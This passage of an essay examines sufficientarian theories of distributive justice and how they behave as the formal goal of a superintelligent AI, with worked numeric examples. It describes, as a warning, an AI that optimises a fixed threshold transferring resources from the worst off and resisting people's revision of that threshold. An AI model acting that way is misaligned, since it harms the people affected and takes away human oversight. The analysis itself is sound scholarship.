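# Sufficientarianism as a Goal for Superintelligent AI

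## What sufficientarianism says, and what it means to give it to an AI as a goal

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in political philosophy that hold that the most important thing about how goods are distributed is that everyone has enough. Each view sets a threshold, the level of some good at which a person counts as having enough, and gives special moral importance to whether people are above or below it. The views differ over where the threshold lies, what people owe one another once nobody is below it, and what people must have enough of. This last element, called the metric, may be money, welfare, or capabilities (what a person is really able to do and be).

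The modern debate began with the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1987, and most of it has been about government policies such as poverty relief, health care and schooling. But a principle about who should get what can also serve as a goal for an AI system. A superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, is the hardest test of such a principle because it might act on its goal more completely than any government has. Small differences in how philosophers word the principle could then greatly change what happens to people.

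### Frankfurt's case against equality

Frankfurt set out the view in "Equality as a Moral Ideal", which argues against economic egalitarianism, the doctrine that it is desirable in itself for everyone to have the same amount of money. He proposed instead what he called the doctrine of sufficiency, that each person should have enough. His test of enough was whether a person is, or could reasonably be, content with having no more. If everyone had enough, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". In *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote instead that such differences would be of "no special or deliberate concern". The later wording seems weaker, because it allows a gap between two comfortable people to matter a little, so long as nobody makes closing it an aim.

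Frankfurt's main complaint about equality was that it distracts people. How much money a person needs depends on what she cares about, what she is trying to do, and what would satisfy her. She can't learn any of this from how much her neighbours have. If she takes equality seriously as an ideal, she compares what she has with what others have instead of asking the harder question of what would be enough for her. He thought this harmed people by teaching them to want things for reasons unrelated to their own needs.

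He also offered an explanation for why equality still looks attractive. He argued that the gap between rich and poor usually disturbs us because the poor have too little, and that the gap itself has little to do with it. Few people are as disturbed by the gap between the well-off and the very rich, though that gap may be much larger in money.

Frankfurt also rejected a familiar economic argument that equal shares produce the most satisfaction overall because an extra dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one. He replied that each extra dollar does not always do less good than the one before. The last payment toward something a person has long been saving for can be worth more to her than any earlier payment.

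*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* (Deveaux, 2017) challenges Frankfurt with research on the harms of inequality, including the OECD's warning that widening gaps in income and wealth threaten growth and stability and make it harder for people to move up economically. This evidence does not bear on Frankfurt's central claim, which is that equality is not valuable for its own sake. He also did not oppose policies that reduce inequality, as a review of *On Inequality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out. But if large gaps push people into poverty or keep them there, someone who cares only that everyone has enough must still pay attention to inequality. By the same reasoning, an AI with a sufficientarian goal would reduce inequality where it causes people to have less than enough, and would have no reason to reduce it elsewhere.

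### Three theses, and the rival principles

Frankfurt's doctrine combines several claims, which Paula Casal separated in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007). Most later writers have used her terms. The positive thesis is that it is especially important that people reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that once everyone has enough, no further principle of distribution applies. Because the negative thesis concerns only distribution, a person who accepts it may still be glad when people above the threshold gain, provided she has no view about which of them should gain.

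The positive thesis alone does not distinguish sufficientarianism, since many egalitarians also think poverty is especially urgent. For a long time the negative thesis set sufficientarians apart, but it also drew much of the criticism, above all the charge that they are indifferent to unfairness among people who are already well off. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) proposed replacing the negative thesis with the shift thesis. On his account, sufficientarians hold that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that once people have enough, our reasons to benefit them further change in nature but do not disappear.

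Sufficientarianism's rivals do not use a threshold. Egalitarians want the differences between people to be small. Critics object that this aim, taken alone, allows removing every difference by bringing everyone down to the level of the worst off, which helps nobody. This is called the levelling-down objection. Utilitarians want the largest total welfare, regardless of who receives it.

A prioritarian also adds up benefits, but counts each one for more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit, who gave the view its standard statement, wrote that "Benefiting people matters more the worse-off these people are". This priority declines gradually as people become better off, with no sudden drop at any level. Maximin, which is closely associated with John Rawls's work, is the rule of raising the worst-off person as far as possible. Egalitarians compare a person's level with other people's, whereas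 sufficientarians compare it with a fixed standard. For a sufficientarian, therefore, a person's claim on others does not grow when her neighbour becomes rich.

### Timmer's redefinition

A more recent proposal no longer defines sufficientarianism by the three theses. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, argues that anyone who defends a threshold is committed to three claims, and that only sufficientarians accept all three.

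- **The continuum claim.** At least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on one scale of the same good. For Frankfurt the scale is amounts of money, and the threshold cuts it into "not enough" and "enough".
- **The priority claim.** We have non-instrumental reasons to prefer benefits in some ranges to benefits in others. The reason for the preference is the range itself, and not some further aim, such as equality, that the preference happens to serve.
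- **The deficiency claim.** The lower a range is on the scale, the more priority benefits in it have. Without this, a view that favoured people above the threshold would also qualify.

Timmer then sorts rival theories by the claim they reject. Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept that people stand in different ranges on one scale, but they give no range a special status of its own, so they reject the priority claim. Rawls ranks some benefits strictly above others, with basic liberties before equal opportunity and equal opportunity before the distribution of resources. But these are different goods on different scales, so he rejects the continuum claim.

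The definition includes many people who would not call themselves sufficientarians. The philosopher Larry Temkin, usually counted among the egalitarians, accepts that great suffering or need may have its own urgency, and on Timmer's account this makes him a sufficientarian for whom sufficiency plays a minor part. Timmer accepts this result. He thinks the real disagreements are about the metric, how strict the priority is, and what he calls range principles, the rules for distributing benefits within a single range. Priority may be absolute, so that any improvement below the threshold outweighs every improvement above it, or improvements below the threshold may only get extra weight. Above the threshold, a sufficientarian may be an egalitarian, a utilitarian, or have no principle at all.

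The breadth of Timmer's definition is a weakness in a label for a school of thought, but it is useful to anyone building a goal from the idea because it shows how much the word "sufficientarian" leaves open. Two AI systems could both satisfy the definition and behave quite differently if their designers made different choices about the metric, the strictness of the priority or the range principles.

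### A principle as a value target

An AI's value target is the goal or standard it is built to serve. Choosing that target is a separate problem from getting it reliably into the system. *Potential alignment targets for a sovereign superintelligent AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes such a target as the goals, values or utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, with the agent preferring higher scores) that people might want to instil in a superintelligence if they had already solved the technical problem of doing so. "Sovereign" here means that the system acts without close human control. Another discussion on the forum, *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment*, divides the possible targets into two camps. In the first, the AI only follows people's instructions and accepts correction. In the second, it has a set of ethical values and acts on them. A sufficientarian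 target belongs to the second camp.

Turning a principle into a target of this kind takes more than restating it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), a paper on fairness in automated decisions, writes sufficientarianism as a formal criterion. With uᵢ for the level of person i and θ for the threshold, it reads:

uᵢ > θ for every (equally deserving) person i

Sufficientarianism sets a test that a distribution passes if everyone is above the threshold θ and fails otherwise. If the AI can bring everyone above θ, it should do so. If it cannot, every option fails, and the test gives no basis for choosing among them. An AI that must act anyway needs a way to rank the failures from better to worse. The paper suggests one natural measure, the share of people above the threshold, but other measures can rank the same options differently. For an AI, the variants of sufficientarianism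 are different ways of completing the ranking.

As of October 2026, no published proposal appears to name sufficientarianism as a goal for a superintelligence, though some work is close in spirit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that training AI on the idea of endless growth, rather than on "the idea of enough", creates a large existential threat. It recommends replacing optimising with satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best one. Its aim is for AI to help meet everyone's needs within planetary boundaries. But many of its recommendations, such as governing AI as a commons or limiting the energy that data centres use, are addressed to the societies around the AI.

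Others have written distributive principles directly into an AI's objective, without a threshold. Heitzig and Potham (2025) design an objective function that aggregates human power, meaning people's ability to pursue diverse goals, with aversion to inequality and risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers which measures of social welfare a transformative AI might maximise. It starts from the utilitarian sum and generalises it to a family of measures with two parameters, one for aversion to inequality and one for how much population size counts. Neither parameter sets a level at which a person has enough. The paper also warns that whatever values an AI has for these parameters, some people will certainly have different ones, and the same would be true of a threshold.

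Philosophers of sufficiency have mostly had agents other than AI in mind. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) observes that contributions to the field typically take for granted that sufficientarian rules should serve as benchmarks and guide redistributive policy where people fall short. Frankfurt was more cautious and insisted that his arguments had no political implications. Applying his doctrine to policy therefore already goes further than he did, and making it an AI's goal goes further still.

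A state has limited means, so it seldom gets everyone to any demanding threshold, and the question of what to do after that rarely comes up. A legislator can therefore accept the negative thesis without ever having to act on it. A superintelligence might get everyone to the threshold early and then spend most of its existence beyond that point.

Officials also do not apply a principle of distribution on its own. They work among laws, rights, customs and competing aims, and they rule out monstrous ways of meeting a target without being told to. An agent whose only goal is the principle would have no other values to rule those methods out. The levelling-down objection, usually raised against egalitarianism as a theory, shows what this could mean. An AI that valued only equality could pursue it by making better-off people worse off, and that might be the easiest way to achieve it.

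The most important change is probably in how mistakes get corrected. Voters can remove a government, courts can strike down its decisions, and a parliament that has set the poverty line too low can raise it. Part of the philosophical defence of thresholds depends on this. Critics object that any exact threshold is arbitrary and ask why it should be 10 and not 9. Timmer answers that a threshold can be arbitrary without being objectionably so, and that fair democratic procedures are one good way to set it. But he describes the result as provisional, and legitimate only if people have ways to challenge it. A superintelligence that treated the threshold as fixed, and had the power to keep it there, would violate this condition. Anyone using Timmer's defence for an AI's goal would have to build in some way for people to revise the threshold.

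Such decisions arguably should not be handed to an AI at all. One commenter on *Potential alignment targets for a sovereign superintelligent AI* writes that the prospect of directly working out what the future should be "terrifies me", and would rather have a powerful AI set up a process in which humans decide. An AI might also hold a sufficientarian principle as one consideration among many. Either design would be safer than a superintelligence with a single fixed principle. The single principle is still better for comparing variants of sufficientarianism, because no other goals can obscure what each variant permits or requires.

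### Four people and three options

For example, four people are at levels 2, 9, 12 and 40 on some metric, such as welfare, that can be compared between people. The threshold is 10, and anyone at or above it has enough. An AI can bring about exactly one of three outcomes.

| Option | Resulting levels | Total | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (2, 9, 12, 40) | 63 | 2 |
| A | (2, 10, 12, 40) | 64 | 2 |
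| B | (8, 9, 12, 40) | 69 | 8 |
| C | (2, 9, 40, 90) | 141 | 2 |

Option A gives one point to the person at 9. Option B gives six points to the person at 2, who still remains below the threshold. Option C gives 78 points to the two people who already have enough and nothing to the two who don't.

An AI with a utilitarian goal maximises the total, u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄, and chooses C by a wide margin. The total doesn't depend on who gains, so it doesn't matter that all the gains go to the people who were already best off. An AI with a maximin goal compares only the lowest level in each option and chooses B, since 8 is more than 2. It would still choose B if C offered the two best-off people a million points each.

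Egalitarians also favour B on the usual measures of inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and rises towards 1 as inequality grows, is about 0.36 for B, 0.45 for A and 0.52 for C.

A prioritarian's choice depends on how quickly the weight of a benefit falls as its recipient becomes better off. She maximises f(u₁) + f(u₂) + f(u₃) + f(u₄), where f rises more and more slowly as u increases. If f is the square root, the sums are about 14.4 for A, 15.6 for B and 20.2 for C, so she chooses C, as the utilitarian does. If f(u) = −1/u, which gives much more priority to the badly off, the sums are about −0.71, −0.34 and −0.65, so she chooses B.

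None of these rivals chooses A, because its benefit is smaller than B's and goes to a better-off person. No prioritarian weighting can reverse that. The only thing in favour of A is that it brings someone up to the threshold. Timmer notes that giving priority to people below the threshold can mean either putting benefits to those people first or putting first the benefits that lift someone over the threshold, and that sufficientarians need to decide which prevails when the two conflict. They conflict in the choice between A and B.

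## Getting as many people as possible to the threshold

An AI that chooses option A prioritizes getting people over the threshold. Philosophers call this the headcount view. When not everyone can have enough, it ranks distributions by how many people do. The view looks harsh compared with choosing B, because it passes over the person at level 2, but it looks much better when anyone left below the threshold dies.

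### Lifeboat cases

Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource, such as food or medicine, to stay alive, with only forty units available. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Saving even one life therefore requires giving some people more than others. Philosophers call these lifeboat cases, because some people will fall below a critical threshold however the supplies are shared.

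Maximin also does badly. If the levels are units of food, a maximin agent chooses equal shares, because the lowest share is then four instead of zero. If the levels are life and death, at least two people die whatever the agent does, so the lowest level is the same in every outcome and the agent has no reason to save anybody.

The case is weaker against utilitarians, who would also save eight people rather than none because eight lives usually contain more welfare. A prospect utilitarian, who measures each person's welfare from a reference point, would do the same. The headcount view differs from utilitarianism when saving more people produces less total welfare. Suppose a rescuer can save either eight people who will have just enough, or seven who will live very well and have more total welfare. The headcount view favours the eight, and many people would agree that nobody's claim to rescue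 should depend on how well her life will go afterwards.

The economist John Roemer gave the view its standard wording, which advises an ethical observer to "maximize the number of people who have enough" (quoted in Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani 2022, *Sufficientarianism*). Shields lists Roemer as both an advocate and a critic of the view. The other advocates he names include Frankfurt; Ed Page, who applies it to climate change and future generations; and Dale Dorsey, who defends it in a 2008 paper on the basic minimum. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, argues that critics have misunderstood headcount principles and that sufficientarians should endorse them.

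### The objective

Written as a goal for an AI, the view is:

minimise H, the number of people i with uᵢ < θ

This is the same as Roemer's version as long as the population is fixed. If the population can change, an AI could also lower H by removing people below the threshold. In the four-person example, H starts at 2. It falls to 1 under A and stays at 2 under B and C, so the AI chooses A. If A were unavailable, the AI would have no preference among B, C and doing nothing, even though B quadruples the level of the worst-off person.

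The choice also depends heavily on exactly where the threshold is. With θ at 10, the AI chooses A. With θ at 9, each option leaves one person below the line, so all three tie. With θ at 8, the AI chooses B because only B brings everyone up to the line. Timmer allows that a threshold may be vague, so that some levels are not clearly above or below it. He suggests treating those levels as below the threshold, putting the burden of proof on whoever says they are above it, or leaving them to the decision-maker's discretion. If the designer of an AI that minimises H chose the third approach, they would be leaving much of the decision to the AI.

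### Axioms that lead to counting

*Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023) identifies four axioms, or general conditions on how to rank outcomes. The only rule that satisfies all four is to count the people who reach the threshold, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept that rule.

- **Weak order.** The ranking compares every pair of outcomes, and does so consistently: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
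- **Symmetry.** It makes no difference which person has which level.
- **Separability.** In comparing two outcomes, we can ignore anyone whose position is the same in both.
- **Sufficientarian judgment.** Suppose everyone has the same, and then a change to Alice's share makes society worse. No change to Bob's share can now make society better. If moving from (5, 5) to (0, 5) is a loss, for instance, then (0, 7) cannot be better than (0, 5).

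The last axiom, sufficientarian judgment, is their own, and the proof depends on how it conflicts with separability. Suppose three levels of a person's life matter, namely good, middling and bad. Start with everyone at middling and move Alice down to bad, which makes society worse. Sufficientarian judgment implies that raising Bob from middling to good cannot now be an improvement. But separability implies that it must be, because it would be an improvement if Alice were still at middling, and her level shouldn't affect the comparison. So at most two levels can matter, which we may call enough and not enough, and symmetry then leaves only the number of people at each level to compare.

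Someone who wants to put the worst off first may find sufficientarian judgment attractive and still reject counting how many people reach the threshold. Maximin satisfies every axiom except separability. In the four-person example, the person at 2 gets nothing under either A or C. If we leave her out, maximin favours A, because the lowest remaining level is 10 in A and 9 in C. If we include her, the two options tie. A defender of counting has to say that her presence should not change the ranking. A defender of maximin can answer that the presence of someone in a desperate state should make the other differences unimportant.

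The theorem also doesn't establish what counts as enough, only that there is some set of favoured positions and that the ranking counts the people in it. *Haves and Have-Nots* needs a further axiom, that more for everyone is never worse, to ensure that anyone with more than a sufficient amount also has enough. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* objects to calling an axiom "sufficientarian judgment" when a rule that counted the people who do not have too much would also satisfy it. Its own result starts from a yes-or-no verdict on whether each person has enough. Counting the people with a yes is then the only ranking that ignores people's identities and always places an outcome higher when one person's verdict changes from no to yes while the others stay the same.

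If only two grades of life matter, both results make counting the people who reach the threshold look almost unavoidable. Neither result supports that assumption, which is nearly true in a lifeboat but much harder to believe about welfare in general.

Alcantud and colleagues derive the count in a different way, and they are more openly uneasy about it. Under one of their axioms, which protects the worst off, there is some level at which it is better for everyone to stay than for one person to fall below it so that all the others can rise to a higher common level. Another axiom concerns raising one person to the highest possible level. Take two people on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that (0.9, 0.1) is better than (0.2, 0.3). The axiom then implies that (1, 0.1) is at least as good as (0.99, 0.3), although the first person is only 0.01 better off in (1, 0.1) and the second is 0.2 worse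 off. They warn that this axiom can have "extremely inegalitarian consequences", and add that anyone who finds one of their axioms unacceptable must reject the view.

### One unit against ninety-eight

Shields gives a counterexample to the claim that only two grades matter. In it, the threshold is 100, one person is at 99 and another is at 1. We can either give the first person one unit, which would bring them to 100, or give the second person 98 units, which would bring them only to 99. On the headcount view, we should help the first person, however miserable life at level 1 is.

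How damaging this is depends on what the units are. If they are doses of a medicine that works only as a full course of 100, the second person dies whether she has one dose or 99, so giving her 98 more would waste them. If they are units of welfare, going from 1 to 99 transforms her life, yet on this view the change has no value. Lifeboat cases are persuasive because they are like the medicine case. Anyone who wants to apply the view more widely has to explain why cases like the welfare one should get the same answer.

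### What an AI that minimised the count would do

The consequences below follow from the formula and are not claims made by defenders of the headcount view. Suppose the threshold is 10, five people are at levels 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2, and an AI has 12 spare units and can also move units between people without loss.

The AI can bring the first three people to 10 for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, which leaves five. That is not enough for the person at 3, who needs seven, or the person at 2, who needs eight. Giving the five units to the person at 2 would more than triple her level, but the AI has no reason to do so because H would not change. In general, an AI with limited resources would begin with the people who need the least to reach the threshold and leave those furthest below it with nothing. Governments judged by the poverty rate, which is also a headcount, have the same incentive.

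The AI can leave fewer people below the threshold if it takes units from those it doesn't help. If it takes both units from the person at 2 and adds them to the five left over, it has the seven that the person at 3 needs. Four people then end at 10, one ends at 0, and H is 1. No option has a lower H, so the objective requires this transfer or another that does as well. The AI could just as well take all nine units from the person at 9 and lift the other four to 10, because the objective doesn't protect anyone in particular.

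Dorsey calls cases of this kind "upward transfers", and Alcantud and colleagues construct one on their 0–1 scale. The threshold is 1/2, one person is at 3/8, another is at 1/4, and everyone else is at 1. Transferring 1/4 from the second person to the first puts the first at 5/8 and the second at 0. Judged by the number of people who reach the threshold, this is an improvement, although the gain is no larger than the loss and the person who loses was already the worst off.

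People above the threshold can lose out too. If a sixth person, at level 20, joins the group of five, the AI can take ten units from her. It then has 22 to spend, exactly what it needs to bring the other five to 10. Most people would probably accept that redistribution. But everyone is then exactly at the threshold, and the AI has no reason to let anyone rise above it. Whenever someone new falls below, the AI can take whatever other people have above the threshold to lift her. Frankfurt wrote that having enough "pertains to meeting a standard rather than to reaching a limit", so he would not have wanted the threshold to become a ceiling, but the formula allows it to.

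### Whether abundance removes the problem

All these conflicts arise because the AI can't bring everyone to the threshold. A superintelligence that could produce far more than people do now might bring all five to 10 without neglecting anyone or taking from anyone below the line. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* notes that abundance, meaning an end to scarcity, would presumably make sufficiency very easy or even trivial to achieve, and that everyone could have enough well before then.

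Some people might remain below the threshold no matter how much was spent on them. Suppose a person with an incurable and painful illness is at level 2, and the best possible treatment would bring her to 8, which is still below the threshold. H is the same whether or not she gets it, so an AI that only minimised H would be indifferent between treating her and leaving her in pain, even if the treatment cost nothing. When resources are scarce, a defender of this goal can say that the money did more good elsewhere. This defence fails when resources are abundant, and the people the AI still neglects are likely to be among the worst off.

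A designer could add a tie-breaker so that when two options have the same H, the AI prefers the one that leaves people less far below the line. The AI would then treat the ill person. But because the tie-breaker applies only when H is equal, it would not stop the AI from giving one unit to Shields's person at 99 instead of giving 98 units to the person at 1, or from taking the last two units from someone at 2. A tie-breaker therefore easily fixes the neglect of improvements that take few resources, but not the upward transfers, which come from the count itself.

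### Restricting the view to survival

Defenders of counting reply that the view is meant for thresholds of survival. If everyone below the line dies, a person just below it is no better off than one far below it, so ignoring the difference does no harm. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* makes a related point, describing sufficientarianism as especially persuasive where having enough means avoiding serious harm or catastrophe.

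This is a good answer to Shields where it applies, but even survival is usually a matter of degree. Four units of food might give someone another week with her family, or an easier death. Many thresholds people care about are also higher than survival. Alcantud and colleagues mention the US Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, which accepted unequal school funding while acknowledging the importance of an adequate education for all. A child who falls just short of an adequate education has still learned a great deal, and a rule that counted only children over the line would ignore that learning. Frankfurt's own threshold, being reasonably content with what one has, is also far above survival, so he could not use this reply to defend his whole doctrine.

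The count can also measure progress without being the goal. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* treats a sufficiency standard mainly as a way to find out whether everyone has enough and to signal when something should be done, and lets other principles determine the remedy. An AI could report H in this way without trying to minimise it. Robert Huseby, who defends sufficientarianism, rejects the count as a guide to policy and favours reducing how far people fall short. An AI with that goal would choose B over A, and would give the 98 units to Shields's person at 1.

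## Absolute priority for people below the threshold

Huseby's goal of reducing how far people fall short settles the choice between A and B, but not how much people above the threshold should give up for that goal. Many sufficientarians think there is no limit, because they give people below the threshold absolute priority. Crisp (2003) gives the best-known defence of this view in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*. He reaches it by rejecting equality and then one version after another of priority for the worse off.

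### Crisp's argument

Crisp begins with the levelling-down objection. In his example, an egalitarian has to see something in favour of putting two groups both at level 9 when one could be at 99 and the other at 100. Crisp thinks the objection gets its force from a principle that applies when the same people exist whichever outcome is chosen. Leaving aside what people deserve, a feature of an outcome that makes someone worse off can't count in favour of that outcome unless it makes someone else better off. He also suspects that people's sense of inequality as unfair grew out of envy, which sympathy then extended to other people's cases.

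Giving priority to the worse off avoids the objection, since it never recommends a loss that benefits nobody. Crisp first considers the strictest form, on which helping the worst-off person always comes first. In his example, one person has a welfare level of 8.9, a thousand people are at 9.1 and another thousand are at 100. We can raise the one person to 9, or raise the thousand at 9.1 to 100. The worst-off person is in serious pain, the thousand at 9.1 are in pain almost as bad, and going from 8.9 to 9 means getting a chocolate. Under strict priority, we should give her the chocolate and leave the thousand in pain.

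So the size of a benefit and the number of people who get it must count too. Crisp supposes that raising someone from level 1 to 2 is worth 100, from 2 to 3 is worth 99, and so on down to 1 for the step from 100 to 101. Ten people are at level 1 and 15,000 are at 98. Raising each of the ten by 50 levels relieves their pain and is worth 37,750. Giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate raises them by one level and is worth more, 3 × 15,000 = 45,000. Changing the weights doesn't avoid this result, because a larger group of well-off people can always bring the total for the chocolates above the total for relieving the pain.

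A prioritarian could reply that the number of beneficiaries matters less when they are better off. Crisp answers with the Beverly Hills case, in which we can give fine wine to one of two groups. The numbers in this case are levels of welfare.

| Option | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 80 | 90 |
| Lafite 1982 for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Latour 1982 for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

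Crisp puts the value of the Lafite at 390 (his own scale gives 410, but the difference doesn't affect the argument). He then assumes that the value of benefits is discounted so steeply as the number of recipients grows that the Latour is worth less than 390, and finds it absurd that ten Rich people should come before 10,000 Super-rich ones. This step is weak, because the chocolate case doesn't require so steep a discount. A prioritarian could cap the value of benefits to any crowd of very well-off people at 37,000, which would protect the ten people in pain and still let the Super-rich have their wine.

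Crisp's second conclusion does not depend on the discount. He holds that once people reach a certain level, "any prioritarian concern for them disappears entirely". Even if the two groups were the same size and gained equally, he would see no reason to favour the Rich.

Crisp explains why priority stops at the threshold by appealing to the impartial spectator, a figure Adam Smith used to describe moral judgment. The spectator imagines herself in the position of everyone affected and favours nobody. Utilitarians make her benevolent, so equal benefits count equally whoever gets them. Crisp makes her compassionate as well, so she cares more about people the worse off they are. Compassion responds to something a person lacks, and on his account it ends when that person has enough. If a very well-off person has a bad headache, the spectator still wishes them well but gives their interests no special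 weight.

### The compassion principle and its threshold

Crisp calls the result the compassion principle. It begins "absolute priority is to be given to benefits to those below the threshold", meaning the point at which compassion enters. Below the threshold, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are, and the greater the benefit. Above it, "or in cases concerning only trivial benefits below the threshold", nobody gets priority. Crisp finds utilitarianism plausible above the threshold, but says compassion has no implications there.

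He accepts a consequence that many readers will find hard to take. If the threshold is 25, we might have to choose between raising one person from 22 to 24 and raising a whole group from 26 to 100. The principle favours the one person, however large the group is, as long as two units are more than a trivial benefit.

In another of Crisp's cases, everyone is below the threshold. We can either free one person from a torture chamber, raising her welfare from 1 to 20, or cure the migraines of several thousand people, raising each from 20 to 21. With enough migraines, the principle might favour curing them. Crisp replies that he has left the weights open, so the size of a benefit could count for enough to put the torture victim first. But he used this same crowd problem against prioritarians, and absolute priority doesn't remove it when everyone involved is below the threshold.

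Crisp rejects basic needs as the threshold because, in a society of very rich people and poor people whose needs are all met, compassion would still be a reason for some transfers to the poor. He holds instead that compassion is appropriate until a being can live a sufficiently good life, and he seriously considers using the same level of welfare for both people and animals. His intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for anyone, and plausibly more than enough, though many people alive today will have less.

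Crisp considers both whole lives and particular moments. If a cinema ticket would do equal good to a person who is always badly off and to a usually flourishing person with a headache, compassion is a reason to give it to the first. But if the flourishing person is dying in pain over several days, he thinks relieving her pain comes before a small lifelong improvement for someone poorer.

### Temkin's reply and Crisp's answer

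Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, argues that the labels in the Beverly Hills case shape how readers respond to it. Words like "Rich" and "Super-rich" make readers think of film stars, whose lives may not improve with another million. Readers who treat the two groups as equally well off will see no reason to favour either, and egalitarians would agree with them. Temkin adds that in a world where millions of children die from preventable causes, he would rather neither group got the wine.

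Temkin offers a different test with two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who both have excellent lives. Andrea's life is slightly better in every way, and she finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, while Becky never does. Temkin says that if he saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed and then let Becky find it. He argues that his reason must be fairness, since neither daughter calls for compassion.

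In *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) concedes that the labels in his Beverly Hills example are misleading, but insists that the example be considered in isolation. We should imagine a god who can rain wine on either of two groups when nobody else exists. Crisp also discusses Temkin's example, in which Temkin can let either Andrea or Becky find some money. Like Temkin, Crisp would let Becky find it, because she would enjoy the surprise more. He then changes the example so that Temkin can't get the bill to Becky, but can kick it into a stream before Andrea reaches it. If Becky's bad luck is unfair, Temkin has some reason to kick it, which Crisp can't accept.

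The stream case is a small-scale example of levelling down, which Temkin had already accepted in principle. He thinks equality is one ideal among several, so a world where everyone is blind can be better in one respect than a world where only some people are, though much worse overall. The case has no force against prioritarians, who would never destroy the money. *Enough is too much* (Knight 2021) describes a better test of their view, a world with only two people, the best-off who have ever lived, whose well-being is at 999 and 1,000. Knight thinks we have slightly more reason to help the one at 999. Crisp disagrees, and neither offers much of an argument to someone with the opposite intuition.

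### The objective

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, give a family of formulas that captures Crisp's principle, apart from its clause on trivial benefits. In a simple version, an AI with this goal would:

1. minimise S, the sum of g(θ) − g(uᵢ) over every person i with uᵢ < θ;
2. among options with the same S, maximise the sum of uᵢ − θ over everyone above θ.

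S is the shortfall, and g is an increasing function that determines how much each part of the distance to the threshold counts. The priority is absolute because the AI compares shortfalls first and considers people above the threshold only to break an exact tie.

If g is linear, so that g(u) = u, S is the sum of the distances. In the four-person example, with the threshold at 10, option A leaves a shortfall of 8, B leaves 3 and C leaves 9, so the AI chooses B.

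A linear g treats every unit below the threshold alike, whether it goes to someone at 2 or at 9. Crisp wants the worse off to count for more, and so do many other sufficientarians, according to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*. Bossert and colleagues therefore make g strictly concave below the threshold, so each further unit a person gets adds less than the one before. If g is the square root, going from 2 to 3 reduces S by about 0.32 and going from 9 to 10 reduces it by about 0.16, so a unit counts about twice as much for the person at 2. With a logarithm, it counts nearly four times as much.

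The shape of g can change the AI's choice. Suppose the AI can give either two units to a person at 8 or one unit to a person at 2. It narrowly favors the person at 8 if g is the square root, but clearly favors the person at 2 if g is the logarithm.

A concave g also stops the AI from taking units from the worst off to lift others to the threshold. In the earlier example of five people at 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2, with 12 spare units, an AI that minimised the headcount brought four of them to 10 and left one at 0. An AI that minimises S with a concave g, and can move units freely, puts all five at 8. With a linear g, the AI has no preference between these two results, because the distances below the threshold add up to 10 in both.

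However, nobody then has enough. In Frankfurt's lifeboat example, a concave g gives each of the ten people four units of food, and they all die. The AI avoids this only if its designer measures people's levels by what the food does for them, so that four units count as no better than none.

Alternatively, the designer can add a fixed penalty k to S for each person below the threshold. Bossert and colleagues' formula allows such a penalty and has Frankfurt's headcount as a limiting case. With g linear, A then scores 8 + k and B scores 3 + 2k, so the AI switches from B to A once k is more than 5. In the lifeboat, any positive k makes it save eight people.

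In *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, Timmer (2022) favours such a compromise. He accepts Shields's objection to a pure headcount, but he also thinks it valuable in itself that a person has enough, so he would weigh the number of people who reach the threshold against improvements below it. However, if the penalty for being below the threshold is large enough, the AI again takes from the worst off to bring others up to the threshold.

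### What people above the threshold could lose

The consequences below follow from the formula, but Crisp does not claim them. If the AI knows exactly what each option will bring, it chooses an option with a slightly lower S over another, however much people above the threshold lose.

*Sufficientarianism and incommensurability* (Cato, 2024) gives an example with the threshold at 10. In one outcome, one person is at 9 and another is at 10,000. In the other, both are at 11. The second outcome is better by a count of the people below the threshold, although one person loses 9,989 units so that the other can gain two. It is also better by the total shortfall, which adds up how far each person is below the threshold. An AI that minimized the total shortfall would bring the person at 10,000 down to 10 to raise the other from 9 to 9.001, and it would do the same to a billion people at 10,000.

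The AI may also take resources from a person who is exactly at the threshold. Suppose g is the square root, one person is at the threshold of 10, and another is at 2. Moving four units from the first to the second leaves both at 6 and reduces S from about 1.75 to 1.43, so the AI makes the transfer. The formula gives priority to benefits below the threshold, and the benefit of rising from 2 to 6 is greater than the harm of dropping from 10 to 6. A designer who wanted nobody to lose what they need to have enough would have to add a separate rule.

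These demands may continue indefinitely. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that sufficientarianism imposes a social maximum at the threshold, not the easily achieved minimum that people expect. Rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent will keep pushing people below the threshold, and as long as money can help them, none is left for small benefits to anyone else.

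A superintelligence might cure many of those diseases, but it might also keep finding new ways to help long after a government would have run out. Suppose one person's illness leaves her two units below the threshold, and each new treatment halves the gap. The gap never closes, so every treatment takes priority over any benefit to people above the threshold. If moments of suffering count as well as whole lives, as Crisp thinks they do, even people with excellent lives would sometimes fall below the threshold, and the AI might almost never get to the second step.

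### Knight's excessiveness objection

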